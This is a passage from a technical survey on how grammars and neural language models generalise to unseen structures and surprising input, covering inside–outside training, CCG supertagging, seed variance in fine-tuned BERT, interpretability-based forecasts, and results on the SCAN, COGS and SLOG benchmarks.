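A second pass computes the outside probability α(A, i, k), which is the total probability of everything around an A that covers words i+1 to k. If β(A, i, k) is the inside probability of that A, and Z is the inside probability of S for the whole sentence, then α(A, i, k) · β(A, i, k) / Z is the probability that a parse of the sentence contains that phrase. In the example with the dog, "the dog on the cat" is a phrase with probability 1/2. Eisner shows that α is the derivative of Z with respect to β, so the outside pass is a case of backpropagation, the method that computes how to adjust the weights of a neural network.

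The two passes together make up the inside–outside algorithm. If a PCFG generated the text, the algorithm gives the best possible prediction of a hidden word, as Parley (2026) points out in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, a study of networks that come to approximate it. The algorithm can also help estimate a grammar from sentences without trees. A program computes how often each rule is expected to occur in the parses, uses these expected counts to calculate new rule probabilities, and repeats the process.

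This kind of training cannot add a missing rule. In Eisner's formula, the expected count of a rule is proportional to its current probability, so a rule whose probability starts at zero stays at zero. Training on thousands of sentences like "The cat on the mat slept" would not restore the rule that parent annotation removed.

### The same sentence in CCG

Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) puts most of the grammatical information in the dictionary. Each word has a type that determines what it combines with and on which side. In *Combinatory Categorial Grammar*, another chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write X/Y for an expression that needs a Y on its right to form an X, and X\Y for one that needs a Y on its left. "Slept" has the type S\NP because it needs a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence. "Saw" has the type (S\NP)/NP, so it combines first with an object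 on its right and then with a subject on its left.

Two general rules do most of the combining:

X/Y Y ⇒ X (forward application)

Y X\Y ⇒ X (backward application)

In the training sentence "The dog saw the cat on the mat", the preposition "on" has the type (NP\NP)/NP. It takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left, and the result is again a noun phrase. The new sentence uses the same type:

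| Words | Types combined | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | NP/N and N | forward | NP |
| the mat | NP/N and N | forward | NP |
| on the mat | (NP\NP)/NP and NP | forward | NP\NP |
| the cat on the mat | NP and NP\NP | backward | NP |
| the cat on the mat slept | NP and S\NP | backward | S |

The type of "on" does not refer to the verb, so the same entry works whether the noun phrase later becomes a subject or an object. As with the PCFG, this depends on the designer's choice of categories. If subjects and objects had different types, the grammar would need a second entry for "on", which the training sentences would not supply.

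The types alone are not enough, because the rules for combining them must also apply everywhere. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, Wei (2026) kept CCG types but replaced the fixed rules with a small network. The network repeatedly updated each word's state from the states of its neighbours, and learned from the outcomes of CCG derivations. It correctly analysed every test sentence in which a PP modified an indirect object, but in each of ten training runs it failed on all 1,000 in which a PP modified the subject. Wei attributes this failure to the training data, where a phrase of type NP\NP never occurred to the left of the main verb. The network had learned a pattern about as regular as a written rule, but too narrow in scope to cover these sentences.

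CCG needs further rules when a phrase is not in its usual place. In "the flight that United diverted", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "diverted" needs an object on its right, but "the flight" comes before it. Type-raising first changes the subject "United" from NP to S/(S\NP), the type of an expression that needs a verb phrase on its right. Forward composition can then join two incomplete expressions:

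X/Y Y/Z ⇒ X/Z

Combining S/(S\NP) with (S\NP)/NP gives S/NP, so "United diverted" is a sentence that still lacks a noun phrase on its right. The word "that" has the type (NP\NP)/(S/NP), so it can combine with "United diverted" to form "that United diverted". This clause has the type NP\NP, the same as "on the mat", and can therefore modify a subject as well as an object.

### Unlimited depth

The rule NP → NP PP has NP on both sides, so a grammar can apply it to its own output. No noun phrase in the four training trees contains more than one PP, but the original grammar gives a positive probability to noun phrases with ten or a hundred. Each additional "on the mat" multiplies the probability of a tree by 1/64 (1/8 for the rule and 1/8 for "the mat"), so the probability becomes very small but never reaches zero. In practice, computing time limits how long a sentence a parser can handle, and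 people lose track much sooner.

In CCG, a phrase of type NP\NP takes a noun phrase and returns a noun phrase, which can then take another modifier. Composition allows unlimited depth in relative clauses too. If "said" has the type (S\NP)/S, type-raising "Emma" and composing it with "said" gives "Emma said" the type S/S. Composing that with "United diverted", which has the type S/NP, gives S/NP again. "The flight that Emma said United diverted" is therefore parsed in the same way as "the flight that United diverted", and so is a version with five more verbs of saying.

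Splitting categories can remove recursion from a grammar. In the parent-annotated toy grammar, the noun phrases NP^NP and NP^PP consist only of a determiner and a noun, so no noun phrase can contain more than one PP. This grammar generates only 39 sentences, whereas the original generates infinitely many. A larger treebank would normally contain nested examples, and a grammar estimated from it would regain the recursion, at least in the positions where those examples occur.

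### Missing words, types and rules

Everything so far assumes that the grammar has an entry for every word. The toy PCFG gives "The hedgehog slept" a probability of zero because it has no rule N → hedgehog. Designers usually set aside some probability for unknown words. A CCG parser normally handles them with its supertagger, which assigns types to words before parsing. Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, notes that modern supertaggers reliably predict the types of unfamiliar words from context, and that this helped engineers adapt CCG parsers to biomedical text. In "Let him easter", a supertagger might give "easter" the type of a verb. The rules would then apply to it as they do to any other verb of that type.

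The type a word needs may itself be missing from the training data. Clark (2021), in *Something Old, Something New*, counted 1,286 types in the 39,604 training sentences of CCGbank, a version of the Penn Treebank with CCG derivations, and 439 of them occur only once. By the Good–Turing reasoning behind Katz's discounts, the share of words that need an unseen type is roughly the number of types seen once divided by the number of training words. At 20 to 25 words per sentence, that is about 439/900,000, or one word in 2,000, so roughly one sentence in 90 would contain such a word. This estimate is for more newspaper text of the same kind.

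Many supertaggers have an even shorter list. Jurafsky and Martin write that most keep only types that occur at least ten times, which leaves about 425. A traditional supertagger treats each type as an opaque label (*Dynamic ordering in sequence generation in Transformers*, 2026), so it cannot choose a type that is not on its list. Some newer "constructive" supertaggers build types from parts such as NP and the slashes, and can produce a type that never occurred in training.

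Rules can be missing too. In theory, composition applies to any two types that match, but Clark (2015) writes in the lecture notes *Parsing with CCG* that successful parsers of English have allowed only combinations that occur in the treebank. Such a parser could still handle "The cat on the mat slept", because NP and NP\NP also combine inside objects. It might fail on a sentence that needs a rarer combination, even though the general rule permits it. Clark adds that developers must supplement the theory's rules with others extracted from the treebank, including some that change one type into another.

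Unlike the toy grammar, a large grammar usually finds a parse even when it lacks a rule that the sentence needs. *Probabilistic Parsing Using Left Corner Language Models* used an unsmoothed PCFG with 14,971 rules from the Penn Treebank. The paper acknowledges that such a grammar cannot generate some correct parses, but maintains that it can always produce some parse. When the correct parse needs a missing rule, the parser therefore gives a wrong analysis, with no sign that a rule was missing. Adding the missing rules with low probabilities would probably not help much, because they would rarely appear in the most probable tree.

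Pareschi found something similar with a CCG parser, which returned a derivation for every one of 2,922 sentences written by large language models. Pareschi also cut sentences off at every possible point, and the parser analysed 77% of the fragments as complete sentences. Some parsers also have a fallback, such as the "skimmer" mode in Clark's parser, which returns a partial analysis when no derivation covers the whole sentence and so brings coverage to 100%. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence that a grammar has the right rules.

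### What the supertagger decides

Jurafsky and Martin's example "United diverted the flight to Reno" can mean that United diverted a flight that was going to Reno, or that it diverted a flight so that it went to Reno. A PCFG parser chooses between rules that attach the PP "to Reno" in different places. In CCG, the choice depends mostly on the types assigned to the words. If "to" has the type (NP\NP)/NP, "to Reno" modifies "the flight". If it has the type (VP\VP)/NP, where VP is short for S\NP, "to Reno" modifies the verb phrase. A third analysis gives "diverted" a type that requires a destination. Once the supertagger has chosen the types, the parser has much less ambiguity left to resolve.

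(CCG also has a harmless kind of ambiguity, in which different orders of combination give the same meaning. Pareschi rewrote derivations to use more composition and type-raising. In all 2,790 cases where both versions had a well-formed logical formula, the formulas were identical.)

The supertagger is usually a neural network, and the types it assigns can stop the parser from generalising as far as its rules allow. Suppose that the supertagger's training data contain PPs only after verbs. In "The cat on the mat slept", it might then give "on" the type (VP\VP)/NP. "On the mat" would need a verb phrase on its left, but only "the cat" is there, so application could not complete the sentence. If "on" had the type (NP\NP)/NP instead, the same rules would derive the sentence.

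Clark reports that early supertaggers, which used hand-designed features, chose the right type for about 92% of words, or about two errors per sentence. A Transformer raised this to 96.2%. To limit the effect of errors, a supertagger can pass several types for a word to the parser when no single type is clearly the most likely. Clark's supertagger passed on an average of 1.7 types per word, and the right one was among them for 99.3% of words. Even so, if the errors were independent, about one 22-word sentence in seven would lack a type it needs.

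When the supertagger passes on several types for a word, the parser may have to choose among several derivations. Jurafsky and Martin describe a method that scores each derivation by multiplying the probabilities the supertagger gave to its types. Clark's best parser adds a second neural network that scores phrases. Both designs use neural network scores to choose among the derivations that the rules allow.

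When Wei gave the fixed rules the correct types for the 17,000 test sentences in the SLOG benchmark, they recovered the right relations between verbs and their arguments in all but 13. Almost all the errors in a parser with these rules must therefore come from its supertagger. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* tested such a parser and found that the parser's accuracy on deeply nested "that" clauses varied widely between random seeds, although the rules never changed.

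The design of the types affects how hard supertagging is. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* compares CCG with AM-Parser, an earlier system whose rules of combination ignore left and right. AM-Parser's supertagger has to use different labels for PPs that modify subjects and PPs that modify objects. In CCG both are NP\NP, so the supertagger can reuse a label from training. AM-Parser's finer labels raise the same problem as parent annotation, except that a network now has to predict the finer label in a position where that label never appeared in training.

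We can say in advance that a CCG parser can analyse "the cat on the mat" as a subject if the supertagger supplies the type (NP\NP)/NP for "on". We have to run the networks to find out how often it supplies that type and how often the resulting derivation gets the highest score.

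## Experiments that predict a neural model's response to surprising input

A neural language model's behaviour may follow a pattern even though the model has no written rules. Bau and Andreas tested whether a simple formula could approximate a network's predictions after a word that does not fit its context.

### The last word or the rest of the sentence

Bau and Andreas divide the text so far into its last word, L, and everything before it, G. They call the context surprising if it meets three conditions, with ε and τ as thresholds:

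- p(L | G) < ε, so L is improbable after G
- p(L) > τ, so L is not a rare word in general
- p(g | the words before g) > τ for every word g in G, so nothing odd happened earlier

One example is "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate...". The second "ate" is a common word and the text before it is ordinary, but pizzas do not eat.

A network might respond to such a context as if it had seen only the last word. This is the local prediction, and it is what a bigram model does:

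p_local(w) = p(w | L)

Or it might respond as if the last word were noise. The global prediction averages over all the words v that could have stood in place of L, weighted by how probable each was:

p_global(w) = Σᵥ p(v | G) · p(w | G v)

After "Let him easter", for instance, the global prediction combines what usually follows "let him go", "let him stay" and so on.

A network could also combine the two. Bau and Andreas tried a linear mixture, λ · p_local(w) + (1 − λ) · p_global(w), and a log-linear one, which multiplies the two probabilities after raising each to a power:

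p(w) = p_global(w)ᵃ · p_local(w)ᵇ / Z

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difference between the mixtures is easiest to see with invented numbers for "Let him easter" and a vocabulary of three words:

| Next word | Local | Global | Linear (λ = 0.5) | Log-linear (a = b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| egg | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| sunday | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
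| in | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The linear mixture gives a moderate probability to any word that suits either part of the context, while the log-linear mixture favours "sunday", the only word that suits both.

### Tests on six languages

Bau and Andreas trained Transformers and recurrent networks. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and update an internal memory after each word. The training languages included three artificial ones, each generated by a random machine with eight states that emitted one of 128 symbols whenever it moved from one state to another. To make a surprising context, Bau and Andreas generated a string and added a symbol that the machine could not have produced from its current state, so the context had zero probability under the training distribution. The construction also made symbols and states about equally informative, so that any preference for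 local or global prediction had to come from the network rather than the data.

For the other three languages, English, Finnish and Mandarin, Bau and Andreas cut real sentences off at random points and added a common word to which their best network gave a probability below 1/198. They took the local prediction from word-pair counts in the training text. They took the global prediction from a second trained network, so that no information about the first network's responses to surprising words could enter the formula.

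Bau and Andreas scored a formula as one minus the total variation distance between its prediction and the network's output, averaged over 100 surprising contexts for each artificial language or 200 for each natural one. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the invented example, the two mixtures are 0.57 apart, so either would score 0.43 as a prediction of the other. To get a rough upper limit, they trained a second network of the same kind from a different random start and scored its output as a prediction of the first network's.

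The local prediction fitted well for English and for the artificial languages, but poorly for Finnish and Mandarin, where the global prediction did better. Finnish has rich word endings and free word order, Mandarin has neither, and English lies in between, so no obvious grammatical difference explains the contrast. Mixtures of the two predictions often fitted much better than either alone, and the log-linear mixture fitted slightly better than the linear one. In several cases a mixture scored close to the retrained network. Recurrent networks were generally easier to predict than Transformers.

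These scores measure how well a formula can describe the outputs, which is easier than predicting them. Bau and Andreas chose the mixing weights that gave the lowest error on the evaluation contexts themselves. A mixture fitted this way can't do worse than the local or the global prediction, because each is a special case of it, so only the size of the improvement is informative. With one or two weights and at least 100 contexts, overfitting was probably slight. But the best weights differed between languages (about equal for English, closer to global for Finnish and Mandarin), and finding them required first observing the networks' responses to surprising words.

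The comparison between natural languages has another weakness. The global prediction came from a neural network and the local one from raw counts, so the global one may have scored better partly because it reflected biases common to neural networks. The networks were also very small (the natural-language Transformers had two layers), and the English training set had only 20,000 sentences.

### Noise during training

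Engineers have some control over how a network handles surprises if training can shift the balance between local and global prediction. Bau and Andreas tried two kinds of noise that engineers already use to reduce overfitting. One replaced random input words with other words, which makes each word less reliable and so might lead the network to rely more on the rest of the sentence. The other, called dropout, set random parts of the network's internal record of the context to zero, which should make it rely less on the rest of the sentence.

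The results went roughly in these directions, but the effects were small. Dropout made the local prediction more accurate in every case. Word replacement made the global prediction modestly more accurate, but in the natural languages it also improved a baseline that ignores context and uses only word frequencies. The networks may therefore have relied less on context of any kind. The global prediction improved without the baseline also improving only in the artificial languages.

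### A proof for a simpler kind of model

Bau and Andreas also proved that we should expect a log-linear mixture from one simple kind of model. For each possible next word, the model has a separate weight for each earlier context G, each last word L and each combination of the two. It adds up the weights that apply, then exponentiates and rescales the sums to get probabilities. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty of ρ times the sum of the squared weights.

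A surprising combination of G and L never occurred in training, so the penalty keeps its weights at zero. That leaves the weights for G and L, and exponentiating their sum is the same as multiplying two separate factors:

exp(θ_G + θ_L) = exp(θ_G) · exp(θ_L)

These factors are nearly the predictions of two smaller models, one trained on G alone and one on L alone. Suppose that on the training data each smaller model's probabilities differ from the full model's by less than ε on average. (This ε is unrelated to the threshold above.) Then each weight differs by at most ε/ρ between the models. The proof applies this limit to four weights and concludes that in a surprising context

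|p(w | G, L) − p_mix(w)| < e^(4ε/ρ) − 1

where p_mix is the log-linear mixture with both exponents equal to 1.

With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.04. If ρ is 0.05 instead, the bound is 1.2, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Bau and Andreas acknowledge that the bound is weak, that it is uninformative when ε is large or ρ is small, and that it makes strong assumptions about how much G and L can each predict alone. They add that a table of separate weights may not realistically describe what a deep network computes. The proof also needs the training error to be an average over examples, but the paper defines it as a sum, which would make the bound looser as the training set grew. The result suggests why multiplication might appear, but does not guarantee that it will in a Transformer.

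### What the training data leave open

The retrained networks had the same design and training data as the original ones but did not predict them perfectly, so some of a network's behaviour in surprising contexts depends on chance. The average of several retrained networks might have predicted the originals better, because each one varies randomly, but presumably still not perfectly.

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, explain why training data doesn't determine what a model should predict after a prompt that has zero probability under the training distribution. The probability of a next word w after a prompt x is p(x w)/p(x). When p(x) = 0, this is 0/0, so any prediction is consistent with the data. The same problem arises in an n-gram model, where the designer supplies a rule for such cases. In a neural network, the prediction depends on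 the design and the training process, without anyone having stated a rule.

In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained sequence-to-sequence models on one or a few examples to see how they generalise when several rules fit the data. They compare the task to a quiz question that gives f(3) = 6 and asks for f(4). The answer could be 6, 7 or 8, depending on whether f always gives 6, adds 3 or doubles. In one experiment, the only training example was a string of a's paired with a string of b's twice as long. They repeated each training run with 100 random seeds and counted how many networks followed a given rule perfectly on strings of other lengths.

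Transformers and convolutional networks, which process a string through small sliding windows, always repeated the output they had seen, whatever the length of the input. The behaviour of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, depended on the length of the training example. With five a's, 97% of the LSTMs with an attention mechanism also repeated the memorised output. With ten, 40% added a constant, 28% doubled the length and 18% repeated the output. With 20, 98% doubled the length. Anyone who had seen these results could predict another run at length 20 with confidence, but not one at length ten. No statement in the program's code specifies doubling, so the prediction would rest on the earlier runs.

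Mészáros and colleagues trained models on much larger sets of strings from artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" already breaks the rule about order, but adding one more a would satisfy the rule about equal numbers. They call it rule extrapolation when a model follows the unbroken rule. The table gives the share of completions that did so, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

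| Language | Chance | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 50% | 86 ± 14% | 45 ± 46% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 50% | 100 ± 0% | 7 ± 21% |
| a's, then equally many b's | 15% | 38 ± 21% | 66 ± 16% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | 13% | 54 ± 28% | 98 ± 9% |
| Equally many a's, b's and c's, in that order | 0.3% | 7 ± 4% | 19 ± 9% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nesting optional | 13% | 100 ± 0% | 98 ± 5% |

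Neither design is best in every case. The Transformer's poor results in the first two languages are little evidence of how it handles surprising prompts, because it also did badly there on ordinary ones. The third language provides better evidence, because the LSTM and the Transformer both followed its two rules perfectly on ordinary prompts. On prompts that broke one rule, their results differed greatly from each other and between seeds. The scores are somewhat inflated, since Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest accuracy each network reached and left out completions that never ended.

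One proposal is that an ideal model would complete surprising prompts according to the simplest explanation of its training data, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation's predictions. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so the proposal can't yield exact predictions. It did fit the observation that, during training, a Transformer first learned to put a's before b's, which is the easier rule, and only later learned to produce equal numbers of each.

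### A hundred copies of BERT

Networks trained on large amounts of natural text also vary between seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used BERT, a Transformer that Google had trained on general text. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time training it further on the MNLI data set to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

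On ordinary MNLI sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer on 93% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set designed to expose networks that rely on shared words instead of sentence structure. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on such pairs, but the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" and "The artists saw the manager", where guessing would also give 50%, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

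Scores varied less in some categories. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", and the second was "The student stopped the doctor", no network scored above 4%. A researcher who had tested a few of the networks could have predicted that the rest would fail here too, but not how they would score on the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one training reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), researchers found that the runs that used sentence structure and the runs that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning that gradually changing one network's weights into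 the other's passes through settings with higher training error.

A larger network can vary more between training runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The error rate on ordinary test sentences had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. The experiment did not test surprising input, and the result may be specific to fine-tuning, which was known to be unstable for the larger version.

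### Attempts since 2024

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) improved on Bau and Andreas in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* by fitting a formula on some networks and testing it on others. The networks were Transformers trained on simple synthetic tasks. In one task, each training sequence records the colours of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns. A network can predict the next ball by inferring which training urn the balls probably came from. It can also predict directly from the colours drawn so far, which works for new urns too. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the output as a linear mixture of these two strategies. The weight on the memorised urns rises with the amount of training and falls with the complexity of what the network must memorise.

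They fitted only three parameters per setting, and the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, even for amounts of training and numbers of urns not used for fitting. This is much closer to real prediction, but they tested the formula only on sequences of the kind the networks were trained on, and they name out-of-distribution (OOD) input as a next step. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares networks with four such idealised strategies, adding a distinction between predicting from single symbols and from pairs. For ordinary text, Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, found that rules based on n-gram counts picked the same most probable next word as a Transformer in 79% of cases on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

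Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined the internals of neural networks for signs of how they would respond to surprising input. They trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could classify the training data correctly either by checking that the parentheses were properly nested or just by checking that there were equal numbers of each kind. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings such as "))((())(", where the two rules disagree, most networks followed one rule or the other. A few accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis, a crude rule that they did not apply to ordinary strings.

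Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings from its attention patterns on ordinary strings alone. Networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule if part of their attention tracked the places where a string had more closing than opening parentheses so far. Surprisingly, disabling the most common version of this pattern made networks apply the nesting rule more often, so the pattern could help predict the rule without causing networks to follow it. The method requires a large set of comparable networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is already known, and Li and colleagues expect it to be harder to use on large models.

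*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts only whether a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion weights, will answer correctly. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Its accuracy was 96% with prices in dollars, 91% with another currency symbol and 80% with typing errors. Huang and colleagues located the part of the network's internal state that normally carries the result of the comparison. For each new question, they copied that part of the state into the model's processing of other questions and checked whether the answers changed as they should.

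When the currency symbol changed, this method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method on eight of ten altered tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that features which cause the model's answers are the most reliable predictors. This seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found, but Huang and colleagues compared different inputs to one model, whereas Li and colleagues compared different models. A feature that accompanies a behaviour in many networks without causing it could help distinguish between those networks without showing when a particular one will fail.

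Other forecasts for large models are also partial:

- *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts unintended effects of fine-tuning before it takes place. For one behaviour in a model with 32 billion weights, it correctly predicted an increase, but its estimate was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.
- *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the average internal activity of a model during its answer from the activity before the first word. The forecasts carried over to some data sets not used in training. They contain information about how the model will behave but do not give the text of the answer.

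Small changes to the input can still lower the accuracy of recent models. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put a typing error into 5% of the words in a widely used set of exam questions. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though its written reasoning usually showed that it had detected the error. The averages barely changed with the placement of the errors, so they are a good guide to the size of the drop for similar questions, but they can't be used to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

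### Rules by design and regularities found by testing

An n-gram model's response to surprising input is predictable from its back-off formula, which designers fix before training. Bau and Andreas instead found their mixture by measuring the outputs of neural networks after training. The mixture describes those outputs approximately and on average, and its weights must be estimated again for each language.

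A regularity of this kind can still be useful. Li and colleagues compare it to the tolerances engineers give for an instrument, which state the conditions in which it may fail. But engineers set tolerances by testing, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input may be unlike anything tested. Even in Li and colleagues' tiny networks, a quarter of the attention components of the most common type changed what they tracked when the strings became unfamiliar. A regularity measured on one kind of surprising input is therefore only a hypothesis about other kinds until someone tests it on those too.

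## Tests on generated sentences with structures held out of training

To be sure that a structure is new to a model, researchers write a grammar, use it to generate sentences with their correct outputs, and keep certain kinds of sentence out of the training set. SCAN, COGS and SLOG are widely used data sets of this kind.

### SCAN, COGS and SLOG

In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a model must translate commands into sequences of actions. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, give the example "look opposite left twice", whose correct output is six actions: two left turns and a look, then the same three again.

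In one SCAN test, the verb "jump" occurs in training only as a one-word command, and the model must translate longer commands that contain it. The correct output for "jump opposite left twice" is the same as for "look opposite left twice", with each look replaced by a jump. This is lexical generalisation, since other verbs appear in the same pattern in training.

COGS also has structural tests. Its formulas number each entity and event by the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. The training sentence "Noah ate the cake on the plate" has the formula

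∗cake(x₃); ∗plate(x₆); eat.agent(x₁, Noah) AND eat.theme(x₁, x₃) AND cake.nmod.on(x₃, x₆)

The star marks a noun with "the", the theme is the thing acted on, and "nmod" links a noun to its modifier. The test sentence "The cake on the table burned" needs

∗cake(x₁); ∗table(x₄); cake.nmod.on(x₁, x₄) AND burn.theme(x₅, x₁)

The other two structural types in COGS involve deeper nesting, one of prepositional phrases (PPs) and the other of "that" clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training sentences contain at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences contain three to twelve.

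*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS to 17 structural categories with 1,000 test sentences each. Several involve a gap, a place where a phrase is missing because it appears earlier in the sentence. In the training sentence "Noah saw the cat that Liam liked", the gap follows "liked", and the cat is what Liam liked. In other training sentences, the gap is the subject of the relative clause. The test sentence "Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to" has a gap after "to", so the cat is the recipient. No relative clause in the training sentences has a gap for the recipient.

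The SLOG training set has 32,755 examples. It combines the COGS data with new sentences that contain relative clauses in object position, questions such as "What did Emma see?", and nesting four levels deep. The depth tests use three levels, which is shallower than some training sentences, and five to twelve levels. Both Wei and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* wrongly state that SLOG has the same training set as COGS, with no relative clauses or questions. This error undermines one of Wei's explanations below.

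### Sequence-to-sequence models on COGS

In 2020, Kim and Linzen's networks scored at most 35% on the COGS generalisation set. Within two years, other sequence-to-sequence models had passed 80%. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller showed that nearly all of this progress was in lexical generalisation. They tested T5 and BART, two Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, and collected published results for models designed for COGS. The table gives the percentage of formulas that were entirely correct.

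| Model | PP in subject | Nested "that" clauses | Nested PPs | 18 lexical types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| Best network designed for COGS | 0 | 12 | 39 | 99 |
| LeAR (structure-aware) | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| AM parser (structure-aware) | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Yao and Koller summarise the networks' structural accuracy as below 10%, which is true of most but not all entries. Another sequence-to-sequence model reached 100% on every type, but its developers had used a grammar to generate extra training sentences with deeper nesting. LeAR and the AM parser build a tree for each sentence and compute the formula from it.

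Length does not explain the networks' failure on PPs in subjects, because those test sentences are no longer than the training sentences. The choice of formulas does not fully explain it either, because T5 also failed on Yao and Koller's version of COGS, in which the model only has to label each word with its part of speech. T5 scored 0% on sentences with PPs in the subject, while a program that gave every word its most frequent label from the training data scored 92%. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produced 11 labels for nine words and labelled "on" as a verb.

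Yao and Koller count even that program as structure-aware because it must produce exactly one label per word, so a very weak constraint was enough on this version of the task. The networks' difficulty seems to be in producing the output. A simple classifier could recover the structure of COGS sentences from BART's internal representation of the input, but BART made little use of that information. Giving BART the correct parse tree along with the sentence left its accuracy at 0% for PPs in subjects, 5% for nested clauses and 8% for nested PPs.

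### How the AM parser combines graph fragments

The AM parser represents a meaning as a graph, with a node for each entity or event and labelled edges for the relations between them. A neural supertagger assigns each word a graph fragment, or marks it as contributing nothing. A second network scores the possible links between words. Fixed operations then join the fragments along the chosen links.

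Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022), in *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, illustrate this with "The boy wants to sleep soundly". The fragment for "wants" has two open slots: s for whoever does the wanting and v for what that person wants. The fragment for "sleep" has one open slot, s, for the sleeper. Each fragment has a type that lists its open slots and what can fill them. Slot v of "wants", for example, takes a fragment that still has an open slot s. The parser needs two operations:

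- Modify attaches the fragment for "soundly" to the node for sleeping.
- Apply fills a slot. It first inserts the sleeping graph into slot v of "wants", which merges the two slots called s. It then inserts the boy into s, so the boy both wants and sleeps.

Apply uses up a slot, so a verb like "said" can take only one "that" clause, but Modify does not, so a noun can take any number of PPs. Both operations work at any depth and in any position, as does the rule NP → NP PP.

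However, the operations do not determine which words to link, so the networks must predict this. In COGS, a PP always modifies the noun immediately to its left. The AM parser did not learn this reliably until Weißenhorn and colleagues gave its link scorer the distance between words as an extra input. Accuracy on nested PPs then rose from 41% to 99%, and on PPs in subjects from 49% to 78%. Accuracy on nested "that" clauses was 100% with or without the extra input, because each verb has only one slot for them.

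The near-perfect results also depended on the training data. Weißenhorn and colleagues used an extended training set of 39,500 examples, in which each rare word occurs in 100 sentences instead of one. With the standard set, the same parser averaged 78.3% over all 21 types, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points between random seeds. It lost most of this accuracy by inserting the wrong word into the right structure, such as "kennel" for "hedgehog". Its average accuracy on structure alone was still about 90%. Without word representations from BERT, that average was 75%, so pretraining does not account for most of the parser's advantage over the networks.

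### Results on SLOG

Li and colleagues tested T5, the AM parser and LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Wei tested a cellular automaton in April 2026 and a parser with CCG types in July 2026. The CCG parser appears twice in the table, once with BERT and once with DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger pretrained network. All figures are mean percentages over five or ten random seeds.

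| Test category | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Automaton | CCG, BERT | CCG, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested PPs, depth 3 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Nested PPs, depth 5–12 | 17 | 21 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Nested "that" clauses, depth 3 | 61 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 19 | 82 |
| Nested "that" clauses, depth 5–12 | 5 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 65 |
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 64 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
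| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 99 |
| PP in indirect object | 54 | 71 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
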